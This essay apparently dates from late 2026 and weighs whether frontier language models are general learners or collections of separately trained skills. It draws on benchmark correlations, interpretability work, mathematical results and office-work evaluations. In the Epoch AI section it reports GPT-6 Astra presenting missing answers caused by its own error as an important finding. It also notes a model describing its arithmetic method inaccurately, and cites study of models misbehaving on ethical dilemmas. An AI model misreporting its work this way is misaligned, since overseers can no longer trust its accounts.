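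Metaculus has considered holding an annual event with new tasks each year that developers would not see beforehand. Builders could then repair their systems between events without spoiling the next test, provided the new tasks differed in kind from the old ones. One reader of the proposal pointed out that to test a company's private model, the examiner usually has to send the tasks through the company's servers, so the company would have to agree not to record them. The ARC-AGI-2 competition avoids this problem by having entrants submit systems that run without internet access.

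### Choices and warning signs

An examiner designing this kind of test must make at least eight choices, and a mistake in any of them can affect the results.

| Choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| How wide to make the class | A small program that can do nothing else scores nearly as well as the best general systems |
| Who makes the tasks | The system's scores drop when someone else makes tasks from the same class, but people's scores do not |
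| How to keep the tasks secret | The system does much better on published tasks than on hidden ones that people find equally hard |
| How many tasks to set | Many of the tasks turn out to be versions of one another, and the failures come in clusters |
| How much practice to allow | The system does as well before practice as after it, on tasks that people have to learn |
| How to score learning | A system can raise its score by playing badly at first |
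| What to count as the system | The builders change the harness between tasks, or it contains instructions that make sense only for this test |
| Whom to compare it with | Ordinary people cannot do the tasks after the same amount of practice |

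## Judging a current model

An outside examiner running such a test on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models of late 2026, can't be sure which tasks are new to the models, because the developers do not publish their training data. The examiner therefore also needs other evidence, such as how developers train the models, whether the models' scores on different tests rise together, what researchers find inside them, and how they handle previously unsolved problems.

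Nobody wrote current models' skills by hand, but a model could still be a learning switch, a single network containing a great many separately trained skills. Or it could be a general learner, which uses what it learned on some tasks to do others, including tasks nobody prepared it for. A real model may well fall somewhere between the two.

### Adding skills one at a time

The case for calling the models learning switches starts with what their developers pay for. Thane Ruthenis made it in September 2025, in a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Ruthenis quotes a passage that describes companies spending billions of dollars on doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities. The companies also build practice environments, including exact copies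 of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon. The passage compares this to the era of expert systems, programs into which people wrote specialists' rules of thumb by hand.

Ruthenis thinks the comparison is exact, and his main example is Cyc, a long-running project to build general intelligence out of such rules. Its builders expected Cyc to start learning by itself once it had enough rules. When it failed at a problem, staff phoned an expert to ask how to solve it and wrote the answer into the program. Cyc grew to 30 million statements, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and Ruthenis considers it doomed. He argues that language models follow the same plan, except that the rules now come from training, which he admits is far more efficient than coding them by hand. He thinks that with unlimited computing power the result would behave like a general intelligence, as would an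 unimaginably large flowchart, but would not work like a general intelligence inside.

His description of the spending seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because companies would also buy specialised data if each purchase improved many abilities at once. Medical schools set anatomy exercises, but that doesn't mean their students can learn only one subject at a time. The researcher Vladimir Nesov replied to Ruthenis that, after the models' results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, people could no longer rule out that models of roughly that size would become AGI. He agreed that they were not AGI yet, but his reason was that they did not keep learning after training.

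If developers had to buy data for every skill separately, a model should do badly at skills for which they had bought none. Robotics partly tests this. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that the model controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it also beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots. Its training surely included a good deal about objects, cameras and code, so the tasks were not entirely new to it. But using that material to move a robot arm is transfer, which a collection of sealed modules could not do.

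Scores on public and hidden tasks are less favorable. GDPval is a public set of work tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, extended it with tasks that the company keeps private.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extension | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
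| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The hidden tasks may be harder, which would lower every score, but that alone does not easily explain why Fable 5 did worst of the five on the public tasks and best on the hidden ones. Some of the other models' public scores probably reflect practice on similar material. Even so, all five got more than half marks on the hidden tasks, where a switch that held only the answers to the public tasks would have got almost nothing.

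*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) shows both narrow and broad learning in the same family of models. The researchers wanted older Claude models to behave better, and tested them partly on fictional dilemmas. Training directly on similar cases improved the score on this test but not the results of separate audits, which is how a learning switch would respond. But when they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different activity, its own misbehaviour on the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

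So the choice of training material can determine whether a model applies a lesson to new situations. The experiment tested conduct, not skill, so mathematics or bookkeeping may not generalize in the same way. Still, it gives an examiner good reason to distrust a high score when the developers have trained the model on close copies of the test.

### Why scores rise together

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which one might not expect if every skill were separate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only slightly lower, 0.68, for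 pairs from different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes further by using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that was good at graduate-level science questions tended to be good at fixing software too.

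Scores that rise together don't necessarily measure general intelligence, even though people's scores on mental tests also rise together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. He treats 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as the people taking a test and 14 benchmarks as its parts, and he includes time in the analysis. A car from 2025 beats a car from 1925 on speed, braking and heating, although a better heater doesn't improve the brakes. Models' scores can likewise rise together over time without one ability contributing to another.

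Money can have the same effect as time. For example, three companies might each build a switch from separate programs for chess, bridge and translation, and divide their spending equally among the programs.

| Company | Spending on each program | Chess | Bridge | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $1 million | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Medium | $4 million | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Large | $16 million | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

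Every pair of columns is perfectly correlated, and a single component accounts for all the variation between companies. Yet the programs share nothing, and somebody has to change one of them to discover this. If the medium company spends another $12 million on chess alone, its chess score rises to 0.80, while bridge stays at 0.55 and translation at 0.65. A general learner would probably have improved somewhat at bridge too.

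Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve performance on all of them at once. In a contingent world, developers work on each ability separately, but the scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

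Models that score high on the second component are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, and relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. Most of the top scorers were Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, though the component was only borderline statistically significant.

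Later models are still uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 on its index for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Differences of this size show that developers can push one ability somewhat ahead of another, but not that the abilities are independent. Better marks in physics than in history wouldn't show that a student's abilities in the two subjects are independent either.

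A more direct test would use a benchmark for an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If general models did about as well on it as their other scores predicted, shared budgets could not explain the result. Epoch AI proposes this test but notes that outsiders don't know what counts as unusual for a model, because they haven't seen its training data.

### One sum inside a model

Researchers can sometimes trace how a network gets an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. They built a substitute for parts of the network from components that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which components influenced which others, and changed some of them to see whether the output changed as expected.

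One of the prompts asked for 36 + 59. The model neither recalled a memorized answer nor used the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

1. Some components registered the approximate size of each number, and others registered the last digits, 6 and 9.
2. One path through the network combined the approximate sizes and arrived at a total somewhere near 92.
3. Another path used what amounts to a small stored table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
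4. Later components combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, which is how people do the sum but not how the network had done it. Under the Metaculus rules, such an explanation could have counted as a sign of a unified system.

So the model solves even a small sum with several rules instead of one procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in other language models. Many neurons each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and favoured the answers that fitted it, and their combined effect produced the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general algorithm or memorised answers.

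The rules are much smaller than tasks, and different tasks can share them, so finding them doesn't show that the model is a big switch. Lindsey and colleagues found that the component for 6 + 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The text contained no plus sign and no request for a sum. If the model were a switch between separate programs, the program for references would need its own arithmetic.

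The experiment is therefore evidence of a shared part, which separates a general learner from a set of isolated modules. But the skill involved is very small, and the model is far weaker than those of late 2026. Sharing a table of last digits does not imply sharing what a model needs to plan a research project or judge a drawing.

### Problems with no stored answer

Mathematics is a more demanding test, because nobody can store the solution to an unsolved problem. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

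This was the most famous of a long run of results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

OpenAI's results from October are particularly useful to an examiner because people helped so little with each problem. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026), the company gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt. The model solved 90 of the 500 leading open problems, and its solutions took an average of three hours' worth of computing each. Alpöge, by contrast, guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis until the model overtook him near the end, so that proof is partly evidence about his ability.

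A problem listed as open may already have been solved. A website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed the status of 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier. A model that had read a paper containing the solution could have answered those from memory. Memory is not a plausible explanation for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years.

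These results rule out a machine that only looks up answers and a fixed switch whose modules handle only problems people already knew how to solve. They don't rule out a learning switch with an extremely good mathematics module. Mathematics suits task-by-task training unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and reward the model for a correct one. Developers can therefore give a model almost unlimited practice, as AlphaZero had at chess.

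Such a module would have to be very broad. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes solutions in subjects from algebra and geometry to probability and logic. The models also don't seem to depend on one trick, such as searching for counterexamples to conjectures. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

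We would learn more about where the ability ends from the failures. OpenAI's model solved at least 372 of its 4,000 problems, or about 9%, but Hindustan Times reports that the company has released no data on the rest. Failing mainly on the problems that people also find hardest would suggest a broad ability with a limit, while failing on whole families of problems, including fairly easy ones, would look more like missing modules. Even complete data on the failures would cover only one field.

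### A day's work at Epoch AI

Results on everyday office work are much less impressive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that uses tasks Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people graded the output against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

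Some of the failures were odd for systems so good at mathematics. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was evaluating could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1, which had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement.

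The November round included newer models, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. That single number for general capability did not reflect a large difference in how useful they were at this kind of work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

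A defender of the learning-switch view can easily explain this pattern. Models are good at work with a clear right answer because developers can build practice environments for it. Such environments are harder to build for choosing a research question or knowing which finding matters. But a general learner might also be weak at judgement, as many clever new graduates are.

Epoch AI's standard is also higher than general intelligence requires. Few people could meet it as a designer, a researcher and a data analyst on the same day. A fairer test would compare the model with a capable outsider who got the same instructions and examples, and would include how much each improved after corrections.

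Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a hard task by attempting it. In July, the systems struggled to do so. This seems to conflict with the very high scores on ARC-AGI-3, where models now learn unfamiliar games in few moves, but those games are small, and the July result is older than Fable 5.2. Current models may learn quickly when the relevant lessons are few and clear, and much less well when they have to work out which parts of a long experience mattered.

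### Has general intelligence arrived?

Philosophers were arguing about this before most of these results came out. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, covered in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They wanted machines to be judged the way people judge one another, from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. In their view, no single test settles the matter, but evidence builds up, and language models have provided more of it than we normally ask of a person.

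They also responded to the objection that models don't set their own goals by comparing models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They responded to the objection that models need far more data than children by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays no worse than one who took a year. That is true of chess skill, but the faster learner would be more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

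The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments that a machine like Block's would meet their starting definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. He also denied that treating people and machines differently is a bias. A quick glance is usually enough to identify a piece of fruit in a grocery store, but it would not be enough for a shopper who knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations.

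Maudlin is right that what we can infer from a system's behaviour depends partly on evidence about how the system came about. But that is only a reason to compare the possible explanations, and a look-up table is no longer a serious one for these models. The table couldn't fit in the universe, and it would contain only proofs its makers already had. When another commenter pressed him, Maudlin replied that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being so large. His reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

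Another commenter, Will Conner, suggested a more useful requirement: a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Conner thought this would exclude language models even in principle, but researchers can measure transfer, and the results so far are mixed. Robot control and the shared arithmetic component are evidence that the models transfer knowledge, but training on test-like cases has had a narrow effect, which is evidence against it.

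Part of the disagreement is over how much a system must do. In One Useful Thing, Mollick uses a deliberately limited definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there and calls it "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The label seems fair for a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but still fail to meet an employer's standard for a chart. The label leaves open whether the gaps are missing modules that developers will have to add one by one, or weaknesses that will shrink as the whole system improves.

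To make progress on that question, an examiner needs evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. In this table, the learning switch has modules that improve with practice but share nothing with each other.

| Evidence | Fixed switch | Learning switch | General learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on one task | Not possible without rebuilding a module | Improves that task only | Often improves related tasks as well |
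| Scores across many models | Rise together if builders spend evenly on all modules | Rise together if developers spend evenly on all skills | Rise together even when developers concentrate on a few skills |
| Internal structure | A separate routine for each task | A separate learned part for each task | Parts that many tasks use |
| Hidden tasks of a familiar kind | Fails if it stored answers; succeeds if it has a working program | Succeeds if practice covered similar tasks | Succeeds, with little drop if the tasks are equally hard |
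| Unsolved problems | Fails unless a module contains a method that reaches them | May succeed in fields where it has practised | May also succeed in fields where it has practised little |
| Unfamiliar work with feedback | Makes the same mistakes until someone rewrites it | Improves only where a suitable module can keep learning | Improves, and uses the lesson in other work |
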